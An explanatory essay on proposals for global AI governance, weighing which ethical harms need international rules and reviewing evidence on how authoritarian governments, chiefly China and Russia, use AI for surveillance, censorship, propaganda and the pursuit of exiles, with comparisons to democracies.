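# Global governance of AI as a check on ethical harms and on misuse by authoritarian governments

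## The proposal and the terms it uses

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules, institutions and agreed practices that guide states and companies across borders in building and using AI, without a world government. Some of it already exists as United Nations bodies, a few treaties, summit declarations and technical standards. Many people want much more. They tend to argue both that AI raises ethical problems that cross borders and that authoritarian governments can use it to control their own people and threaten everyone else. They think stronger international rules would deal with both problems.

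In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, cofounders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed the best-known version, an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, so the comparison implied that governments would admit inspectors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, the search for one central body had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper instead forecast a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with different members and jobs, none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds, clubs of large economies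 and networks of cities. This arrangement leaves gaps and duplicates work, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another.

The Carnegie Endowment paper gave such a complex four functions: building shared scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, spreading the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. Only the last is mainly about stopping a state from doing something it wants to do. An authoritarian government could take part in much of the rest without reducing its surveillance.

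More recent versions of the proposal vary in how much they ask for. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, criticizes the current patchwork of standards, resolutions and summits in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* for limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement, or some mix of these. He wants the UN at least to broker agreements across borders and at most to help spread enforceable legal instruments, which is far less than an inspectorate. The subject returned to the top of the UN's agenda in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that several rival executives backed him but did not help work out the details.

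Any institution's rules can be binding or non-binding. Binding rules create legal duties for the states that accept them, usually by treaty. Non-binding rules, such as declarations and statements of ethical principle, only state expectations.

### The technical terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and people in the field dispute whether any existing system qualifies.

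A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can therefore lose the label without changing, when better models are released.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its maker has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The maker cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access.

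Compute means both the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the calculation those chips perform. A chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship and power, unlike a file of parameters.

Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical system that exceeds humans in essentially every intellectual domain, a step beyond AGI, as Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* explains. But since September 2026, American officials have applied the term to AI in general. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* traces the change from President Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, through a Security Council speech the next day by his science adviser Michael Kratsios, to an executive order of 29 September. The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial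 intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI".

The order covers the same technology as before because, for now, it uses the existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human-defined objectives, which would seem to include a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. The order does give Kratsios 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition. In the meantime, an American document about "super intelligence" may concern any kind of AI, while the OpenAI cofounders' proposed "IAEA for superintelligence" covered only the most advanced systems.

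### Who counts as authoritarian

An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections and that courts and the press cannot effectively check. A government that wins fair elections and then bullies judges meets only part of this definition. Governments' descriptions of themselves don't help to classify them, since even China claims to be a democracy, according to the University of Technology Sydney commentary *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026).

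Two organisations publish the classifications that people cite most. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, whose ratings it combines into indices and then into four regime types. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, set out the criteria:

- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks the basic components of democracy, such as free expression and free association.
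- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive, but falls short on those freedoms and on the fairness of the vote.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage, expression and association.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

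V-Dem counted 92 autocracies (35 closed, 57 electoral) and 87 democracies (56 electoral, 31 liberal) at the end of 2025. It separates democracies from autocracies mostly by elections and the freedoms around them, and uses judicial constraints only to separate liberal democracies from electoral ones. So its "autocracy" is probably somewhat broader than "authoritarian government" as defined above, because an electoral autocracy may still have a few judges who rule against the president.

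The other source is *Freedom in the World 2026*, from the American non-profit Freedom House. It gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and weights the two totals equally to rate the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. For 2025 it rated 88 countries Free, 48 Partly Free and 59 Not Free. It also keeps a separate count of electoral democracies, based on looser criteria. Democracy Without Borders gives that count as 106 of 195 countries, compared with V-Dem's 87 of 179.

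The two sources agree about the extremes and part company in the middle.

| Country | V-Dem type at end of 2025 (Nord and colleagues) | Score and status for 2025 (Freedom House) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, possibly closed | 10, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free |
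| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 81, Free |

V-Dem puts India and Russia in the same category, although they are 50 points apart on Freedom House's scale. This can happen because a threshold separates countries by which side of a line they fall on, regardless of how far they are from it. The choice of index also changes the apparent size of the problem. By V-Dem's count, 74 percent of humanity lives in autocracies, whereas 40 percent lives in countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. India alone accounts for roughly half of that gap.

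Measurement error also makes the line between democracies and autocracies uncertain. Nord and colleagues mark 13 electoral democracies that might be autocracies and 8 electoral autocracies, including Mexico and Indonesia, that might be democracies. The number of autocracies could therefore be anywhere from 84 to 105.

Countries also become more or less democratic over time. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and only 18 more democratic. The 44 include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, which lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House gave both Hungary and the United States 93 points in 2005. Hungary has since lost 28 points and the United States 12. Over the same two decades, 19 countries fell from Partly Free to Not Free.

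Authoritarianism is a matter of degree, and a country can become more or less authoritarian within the life of a treaty. This makes it awkward to write rules against authoritarian governments as a class, because someone would have to keep a list of them, and whether India was on it would depend on who kept it. Rules against particular conduct, whoever engages in it, avoid this problem, though they have others.

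### Two kinds of misuse, and a test case for each

Domestic misuse is a government's use of AI to watch, silence, sort or coerce people under its own rule. External misuse is its use of AI against other states or people abroad, for example through cyberattacks, covert propaganda or military coercion. Some conduct is both, as when a security service tracks an exile in a foreign city and questions her parents at home.

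The distinction is still worth keeping because the victims can respond in different ways. A state under attack can retaliate, or offer to stop if the other side stops. Much of international law depends on this kind of reciprocity, in which states keep a rule because others will stop keeping it if they break it. Citizens under surveillance have no comparable leverage, and foreign governments usually lose little when a regime reads its own people's messages.

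The domestic case is hypothetical. The government of a country of 50 million people downloads open-weight models, installs them on its own servers, and uses them to search messages and camera feeds for critics. No foreign AI company can stop this by cutting off service, because the government doesn't rely on one. It doesn't have or need a frontier model. Everyone the system harms lives under the government that runs it, and from the street the building that houses it could pass for an ordinary government office.

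In the external case, also hypothetical, an authoritarian great power trains the world's most capable model and uses it to pressure other states. It might launch a cyber attack on a neighbour's electricity grid, spread propaganda before a neighbour's election, or gain a military advantage so large that the neighbour gives way without a fight. Training such a model takes a very large amount of compute. The victims are governments, which have intelligence services and allies and can withhold trade. But the offender is one of the few states that nobody can easily coerce, and it may well hold a veto in whatever body would judge it.

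Both governments are authoritarian by any index, so the argument over borderline countries does not arise in either case.

### The eight premises

The proposal has at least eight parts, though it is usually presented as a single idea. Anyone who accepts the conclusion relies on every part, knowingly or not.

1. **Some ethical problems of AI cannot be settled state by state.** If national law could settle them all, this half of the proposal would have no work to do; Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that whatever can be done nationally should be.
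2. **AI in authoritarian hands does grave harm, or will.** Otherwise the other half of the proposal has nothing to prevent, and a new institution is a cost without a purpose.
3. **Existing rules leave that harm uncovered.** If present law already forbids the conduct, what is missing is compliance, and another text saying the same thing would add little.
4. **Offenders would accept the rules, or others can constrain them without their acceptance.** Rules that reach only governments with no wish to break them would leave the harm where it was.
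5. **Other parties would see breaches.** This is verification, finding out whether a party keeps a rule, and without it nobody knows when to respond.
6. **Breaches would cost the offender more than they gain.** This is enforcement, and it is needed because a government that pays nothing when caught has little reason to stop.
7. **The rules rest on values that those bound by them have reason to accept.** An institution's legitimacy, its right to make rules, is distinct from its power to impose them, and without this premise it would have only the power.
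8. **The institution would not do worse harm itself.** A body strong enough to inspect and punish great powers is strong enough to be dangerous, and a cure worse than the disease is no argument for treatment.

The argument needs all eight premises to hold, which makes it weaker than it looks. If each premise were 90 percent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all eight hold would be only about 43 percent. This figure is just an illustration, because the premises are not independent. A state that accepts rules willingly is also more likely to admit inspectors, so acceptance and detection tend to succeed or fail together. Effective enforcement, however, makes safety less likely, because any power that makes punishment credible also makes abuse worse.

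Versions of the proposal differ in how much they need each of the eight premises. A UN that only brokers agreements, the least that Oweke asks for, could do some good with weak verification and hardly any enforcement, but an inspectorate on the nuclear model could not. A premise can also hold in the external case and fail in the domestic one, so the proposal may be sound for only one kind of misuse.

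## Which ethical problems need international rules

The first premise requires only that some ethical problems of AI be ones that states cannot settle on their own. National law could handle the rest, and there is a good case for making it the default. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) points out that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue needs it.

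### The case for national legislatures

Voters cannot remove treaty negotiators the way they can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule. Changing a treaty also requires other governments to agree, so a country that comes to regret a clause may be unable to change it.

National legislatures also tend to know local conditions better. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts under a General Assembly mandate, gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit it. The report also compares the United States, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, with Denmark, where data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour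 rule that helps in one country could be pointless in the other.

Separate national rules also let countries experiment. The panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. When nobody knows which rules work, countries will probably learn more by trying different ones than by all adopting the same ones.

But many governments are badly placed to use this freedom. According to the panel, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the field. Shared training and testing could help without binding rules. A more serious problem is that the argument from accountability depends on voters being able to remove their legislature. People under authoritarian governments can't do that, so the argument for national law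 is weakest where people most need protection from their own government.

### Four reasons to go above the state

The most familiar reason for international rules is harm that crosses borders. If one country's factories poison a river that flows into another, the people downstream have no vote in the country responsible, which is an argument for shared rules to provide accountability. But a state can often protect itself without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act binds companies outside the EU when the output of their systems affects people inside it (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). This works on companies that want European customers, but not on foreign security services.

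Competition can also put a state that acts alone at a disadvantage. If strict rules drive companies abroad or leave an army weaker than its rivals, each government may settle for less protection than it wants. The United Nations panel calls this a "race to the bottom" and thinks quick, coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid it. But anyone who dislikes a rule can claim that competition makes it impossible. A reasonable test is whether the government would want the rule if all its rivals followed it. If so, an agreement would solve a real problem. Otherwise, the government is using competition as an excuse. The EU legislated first despite the competition, so the disadvantages of going first are sometimes bearable, at least for a market that large.

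Some wrongs violate rights owed to everyone, wherever the victims live. Most people would deny that a government's torture of prisoners is purely its own business, even if no foreigner is harmed. International rules seem defensible when the victim's own state cannot or will not protect the right. Extending them to every rights violation would make most of criminal law international, since nearly every serious injustice violates somebody's rights. Even when outside rules are warranted, other governments have little to gain from enforcing them. Dennis and colleagues do not include rights violations among the four factors they list as giving states an incentive to make a question international: harm across borders, companies moving to wherever rules are lightest, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for systems to work together.

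Finally, some results cannot be undone. National experiments are useful because a country can repeal a bad law and copy a better one, but this does not help if the first mistake is permanent. The extreme case is lock-in, a political order so well protected that the usual causes of change no longer threaten it. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which proof of a harm may arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Irreversibility makes the case for international rules more urgent, but it is not enough to justify them. Draining a wetland may be irreversible, for example, and national planning law deals with it. A treaty written early, on poor evidence, may also be hard to undo.

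None of the four reasons implies a need for a single world body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralisation as a separate design question and find advantages and disadvantages to it in the history of other international regimes.

### Five examples

The ratings below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move some of them by a step.

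| Example | Harm crosses borders | Competition punishes acting alone | Violates rights owed to everyone | Cannot be undone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Little | Little | Yes | Partly | National law, perhaps with shared testing standards |
| AI-made election disinformation | Yes, if it comes from abroad | Little | Yes | Partly | International rules for foreign campaigns, national law for domestic ones |
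| Mass surveillance of citizens | Little | Little | Yes | Partly | International, almost entirely because of rights |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in unlawful killings | Yes | International |
| Concentration of power through AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people lose self-government | Possibly | International, if AGI would have this effect |

When a hiring tool is biased, the applicant, the employer and the court are usually in the same country, even if the software is foreign. Discrimination is already illegal in most jurisdictions, as the panel notes, and a court can order compensation. Freedom from discrimination is a universal right, but a working national legal system can protect it.

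Whether election disinformation needs international rules depends on who is behind it. The panel cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one incident, robocalls with a cloned voice of a sitting head of state urged people not to vote in a primary. National election law can deal with a party that fakes its opponent's voice, but it can do little about a team working for a foreign government. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, so the damage can sometimes be reversed, but the remedy has serious drawbacks and legal disputes continue. The size of the threat is uncertain. In a controlled experiment, one model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, but the experiment did not include the rival messages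 of a real campaign.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The argument from competition applies to them more strongly than to anything else in the table, because a state that gives them up alone may face an enemy that has not done so. But the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the UN's scientific assessment leaves out one of the clearest candidates for international rules.

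The AGI example depends on a technology whose existence and effects people still dispute. But the panel finds that computing power is already heavily concentrated, with the United States holding 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 percent. It warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". If AGI let one government or company dominate the rest, no other state could correct that through its own laws, and a state that held back alone would give a rival the lead.

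### Why surveillance is the awkward case

The United Nations panel found that AI has expanded governments' capacity for "population-scale monitoring and societal control". When a government uses AI this way on its own people, three of the four reasons give foreigners little standing to object. Everyone harmed lives in that country, and the government could stop without losing anything to a competitor abroad. Permanence is a worry for anyone it imprisons or kills, but pervasive surveillance did not save the East German regime in 1989, and it is uncertain whether AI would change that.

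Some effects reach other countries, and not only through the pursuit of exiles. State control of the media may influence chatbots elsewhere through their training data. The panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. But these are side effects, and a treaty that stopped all of them would not help the 50 million people in the domestic case.

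The case for international rules on domestic surveillance rests mainly on rights, and governments seem more willing to endorse "ethics" in general than rights in particular. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles of 74 national strategies and found that 68 committed to ethical AI use, but that strategies persistently diverged over human-rights goals. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues of 36 sets of AI principles. Human rights appeared in 88 percent of those from private companies but only six of the 13 from governments (46 percent). The government sample is small, so that figure is suggestive at most.

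The reluctance is understandable because a right to privacy gives citizens a claim against their own government. A government that rejects the claim can call outside criticism interference in its internal affairs. The panel's report reflects a broad consensus among its members, who include scientists from China, Russia and Iran. But the members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement that AI surveillance threatens privacy does not bind their governments.

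### How far the ethical guidelines agree

Supporters of global rules often reply that the world already agrees on the principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by collecting ethics guidelines from governments, companies, universities and other bodies. They searched existing online collections and the web until April 2019, and two reviewers independently coded the 84 documents they found. They grouped the codes into eleven principles, five of which appeared in more than half the documents:

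| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm, including safety and security) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Freedom and autonomy, which matter a good deal to people under surveillance, appeared in 34, and dignity in 13.

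Jobin and colleagues found that the documents shared terms but differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Under "transparency", some documents recommended that developers disclose source code, others the limits of a system or the laws that governed it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Documents that called for "responsibility" rarely defined it, and they assigned it to different parties, including developers, designers, institutions and the industry.

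American and British bodies issued 34 of the 84 documents in the sample, and no national body from Africa, South America or China issued any. The search was biased towards English, which may explain part of this imbalance. Still, agreement among mostly Western organisations is poor evidence of what authoritarian governments would accept.

Later reviews found much the same. The Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents and again found no principle common to all, and sharp disagreement about what to do in practice. Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents, including some in Chinese, and found that 98 percent contained guidance with no legal force. Even among documents from governments, which can make binding law, about 92 percent gave non-binding guidance. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed 13 texts published by supranational bodies between 2018 and 2025, and most of these were also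 non-binding.

The UN panel instead starts from harms to people and institutions and derives rules from them. To protect democracy, it argues that regulators should focus less on individual pieces of false content and more on the design of the systems that target and amplify them. To protect rights, it wants impact assessments throughout a system's life and effective remedies for people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. These proposals are more specific than a list of virtues, but the panel has no power to enforce them.

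### Why a shared word does not settle a case

In the hiring example, suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group but 20 in the second could do the job well. In both groups, the tool picks 80 percent of the capable applicants and 20 percent of the others. The tool is fair by a standard called equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in each group.

The tool picks 40 capable people and 10 others from the first group, so 80 percent of its picks are capable. From the second group it picks 16 capable people and 16 others, so only half are. This makes the tool unfair by another standard, predictive parity, which requires picks to be equally reliable in each group. As long as the groups differ in this way, no useful tool can meet both standards unless it never picks an unsuitable applicant. Two countries could therefore sign the same promise of fairness,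 apply different standards, and ban each other's software in good faith.

The term "safety" leaves open whose safety counts. A government could describe an AI system that searches for its critics as a public safety measure. Making that system more accurate and more secure against hackers, as many guidelines recommend, would help it find critics more reliably.

Agreement on privacy is no firmer, since two documents counted as endorsing it differed over consent. Corrêa and colleagues report, again from Fjeld and colleagues, that a 2018 Chinese standardisation paper accepted AI gathering more information about people than they had consented to. An Indian discussion paper called for the public to understand enough to give real consent.

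Someone with authority has to settle such cases by choosing between readings and applying one to the facts. The panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human-rights considerations effectively guided them. Those regulators had a legal mandate and cases to decide, but most of the ethics guidelines provide neither.

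## How authoritarian governments use AI against people

Governments spied on, jailed and silenced their critics long before AI, using clerks, informers and card indexes. The second premise, that AI in authoritarian hands does grave harm, therefore needs evidence of the harm AI adds and not just evidence that a police state uses it. An example of added harm is the arrest of people whom the police would otherwise have missed or had no time for.

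Most of the detailed evidence concerns China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), drew on Chinese procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and official posts. These sources are good evidence of what officials wanted and bought, but weaker evidence of what the systems can do, because vendors and police departments tend to exaggerate.

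### Identifying people

Governments can use face-recognition software to identify strangers, whereas an informer at a protest can recognise only people they already know, such as neighbours. The software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the closest match, and it can do this for every passenger who enters a station.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Moscow's Sfera system, which the city introduced as a modern way to pay metro fares by face. Sfera also draws on passport databases and public service records. By 2022, according to reports the paper cites, police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. That number is small for a city of Moscow's size, but it excludes people who stayed home for fear of the cameras.

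Linked databases are probably as important to surveillance as cameras. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data with records of second-hand cars. Clerks could look up individual records by hand, but they could not keep all of them current for a whole population.

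Chinese police have started to add language models to their surveillance systems. In February 2025, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, announced a platform built with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. They said it could use camera feeds and other sensors to analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. This is fairly close to using AI against domestic critics, although the announcement mentioned suspects rather than critics. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI is still at an early stage in such city surveillance networks, and is probably used mainly to process large amounts of data and direct officials quickly.

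### Predicting who will dissent

Informers can report what people are planning, but sellers of prediction software claim it can rank people by how likely they are to cause trouble, including people who have planned nothing.

The documented cases involve little forecasting. Many Muscovites who had joined earlier anti-government protests reported that police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, before any planned protest. Such arrests require only a list of past protesters and a camera network that can find them.

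Investigations cited by Sania and colleagues found that the IJOP, which looks predictive, used simple rules rather than machine learning to determine whom police detained. Advanced software collected the inputs, and officials could add religious conduct such as donating to a mosque. Early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk, according to Ryan and colleagues, and police had orders to follow the system without question. So the harm didn't depend on the system being accurate. Better AI might spare some of the people whom crude rules catch, but it might also find more of the people the government is targeting.

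Chinese authorities also use AI to assess suspects and prisoners. Shanghai's police, prosecutors and courts share a case-handling platform called the 206 System, which assesses a suspect's "social danger". Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the models or their accuracy. A newer system also monitors prosecutors. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flagged inmates who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened.

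AI can do little to increase convictions in Chinese courts, which acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and had a conviction rate of 99.7 percent. It could have more effect on whom the police arrest, who gets bail and how long sentences are. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the threats AI poses in the Chinese justice system are "of a greater degree, not type".

### Censoring at scale

Software can score every post, image, recording and live stream as it arrives and hold back those that look risky, while a human censor reads one post at a time. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, says its system does this, gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeat offenders. The system can also check group messages, announcements and nicknames in workplace chat.

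Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance build such tools for their own platforms and also sell them to smaller firms that could not afford large teams of censors. Baidu offers a version that runs entirely on the client's own servers, which suits state bodies that want to keep their data private. These companies can profit by making censorship faster and cheaper, an incentive that government censors never had.

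Companies still employ human censors. In 2025 more than 3,000 human-resources companies were recruiting and supplying censorship staff. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for content reviewers, in which employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Software still struggles with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in the official line, and companies also need people to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues say that AI now does much of the censoring. That seems right given the volume of material, but job advertisements cannot show what share of deletions AI accounts for. They expect the need for human reviewers to shrink.

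### Producing propaganda

A recommendation algorithm chooses what each user sees and can promote stories that favor the government or bury critical ones without deleting anything. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required these algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which typically means praise for party policies and national achievements. In 2023, WeChat adjusted its short-video feed to promote "positive" content and to block material it considered vulgar or unhealthy before it could circulate. People may never find out that the algorithm has buried their posts, and other users may mistake the official view for popular opinion.

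Generative AI can also write and illustrate the material. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) interviews Fergus Ryan and takes its title from his words. Ryan is also the first author of the ASPI report, so the interview doesn't independently confirm that report.

Researchers have much better evidence of what the Chinese state demands from these systems than of how the systems affect people's beliefs. To measure that effect, they would have to compare people who saw the propaganda with similar people who did not, which is difficult where one government influences nearly everything people see.

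### Pursuing people abroad

Exiles used to have some protection because few officers back home could follow them or, for small minorities, read their language. A language model can scan posts in that language from anywhere, even if the officer in charge doesn't understand it.

Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases already testing, systems that analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, audio and video. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communications in those languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models analyse these languages badly because companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the state is paying for the work. A government in the domestic case could face the same obstacle if its critics spoke a language that downloadable models handle poorly.

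China also wants to use these tools in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. Three of the ASPI researchers, writing in Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, describe the monitoring as intended for use "both in China and beyond its borders". This is evidence of intent and some testing, but it does not document a case in which agents used such a model to find a particular exile.

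Surveillance of exiles may be easier to govern than other authoritarian uses of AI, because it targets a government's own people in another country. That country has its own police and courts, and it has a reason to object when a foreign service operates on its territory.

### Does AI make repression more effective?

These cases don't show whether AI makes repression more effective or is just the latest equipment. Comparing cities won't settle the question, because police buy surveillance where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most cameras could easily have the most protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) partly gets around this problem for facial recognition in China.

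Researchers used a database of news reports to collect 9,267 events of unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

Unrest led to more security purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had risen only slightly before the unrest. Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the part of unrest that the weather could predict. This gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

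They then used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and the police cannot control the weather. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, such weather should have less effect in places that already have a lot of the software, and they found that it did. In a prefecture with an average stock of the software, a rise of one standard deviation in the index of weather favourable to unrest was associated with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less.

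Further checks support this reading. Facial recognition bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that places that adopt new technology readily were simply calmer. High-resolution cameras had no clear effect by themselves, but facial recognition had a stronger effect when combined with them.

Still, the evidence is not overwhelming. The main result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only two of the four versions the economists report. Given the standard error in the simplest version, the reduction in the weather's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The choice of where to install facial recognition was also not random, even though the weather may be close to random. A contract doesn't prove that police used what they bought, and news reports miss some unrest,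 though the economists argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted coverage of local incidents.

These local governments bought AI after unrest had broken out, so they already wanted to suppress protest and bought it for that purpose. The software then probably made them somewhat better at suppressing protest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

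Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition technology, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. If a rule denied them the technology, they would probably hire patrol officers again. Repression would continue, but it would cost more and might be less effective, which would help the people it targets somewhat.

All this evidence concerns facial recognition, and the data end in 2020. Ryan and colleagues document that Chinese police, courts and prisons have since adopted language models. Evidence of adoption does not show how these tools affect protest, so the 2023 result should not be applied to them without a new test.

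### The surveillance trade

Selling to the police at home helped Chinese companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced around ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This may be partly because such contracts can give a company access to large amounts of police video on which to train its software.

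In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

| Average number of import deals per country | Mature democracies (48) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52) |
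|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies, partly because they are richer. China's deals were split almost equally between the two groups. But compared with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference.

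The timing of purchases again suggests a political motive. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had unrest at home. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technology. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions. The economists see the purchases as one part of a wider effort by these governments to consolidate control, so the figures don't prove that Chinese software caused the decline.

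Some deals in this dataset are quite harmless, such as the security system that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The economists relied heavily on company announcements and news reports, and knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals. American companies may not disclose sales to unpopular governments, although the main comparisons changed little when the economists excluded the United States. The figures cover only what governments bought and don't show how they used it.

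Even so, about 85 percent of the recorded deals had a seller from a country other than China. If China stopped exporting, a government facing protests could still buy elsewhere, though perhaps not on the same terms.

### Democracies and the same tools

Sania and colleagues compared the IJOP and Sfera with four systems from countries that hold competitive elections. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that help a government coerce people or escape oversight. They found many of these features in both groups, although they had expected them to vary significantly with the type of regime.

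In the United States, the company Flock Safety runs a network of number-plate cameras that covers more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the footage. Officers who search the network have to log a reason, but many enter reasons so vague that audits are useless. Federal agencies can also get around state laws on the data through informal sharing with the police. In the United Kingdom, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition under a patchwork of recommendations, and officers have wide discretion to decide when its use is proportionate.

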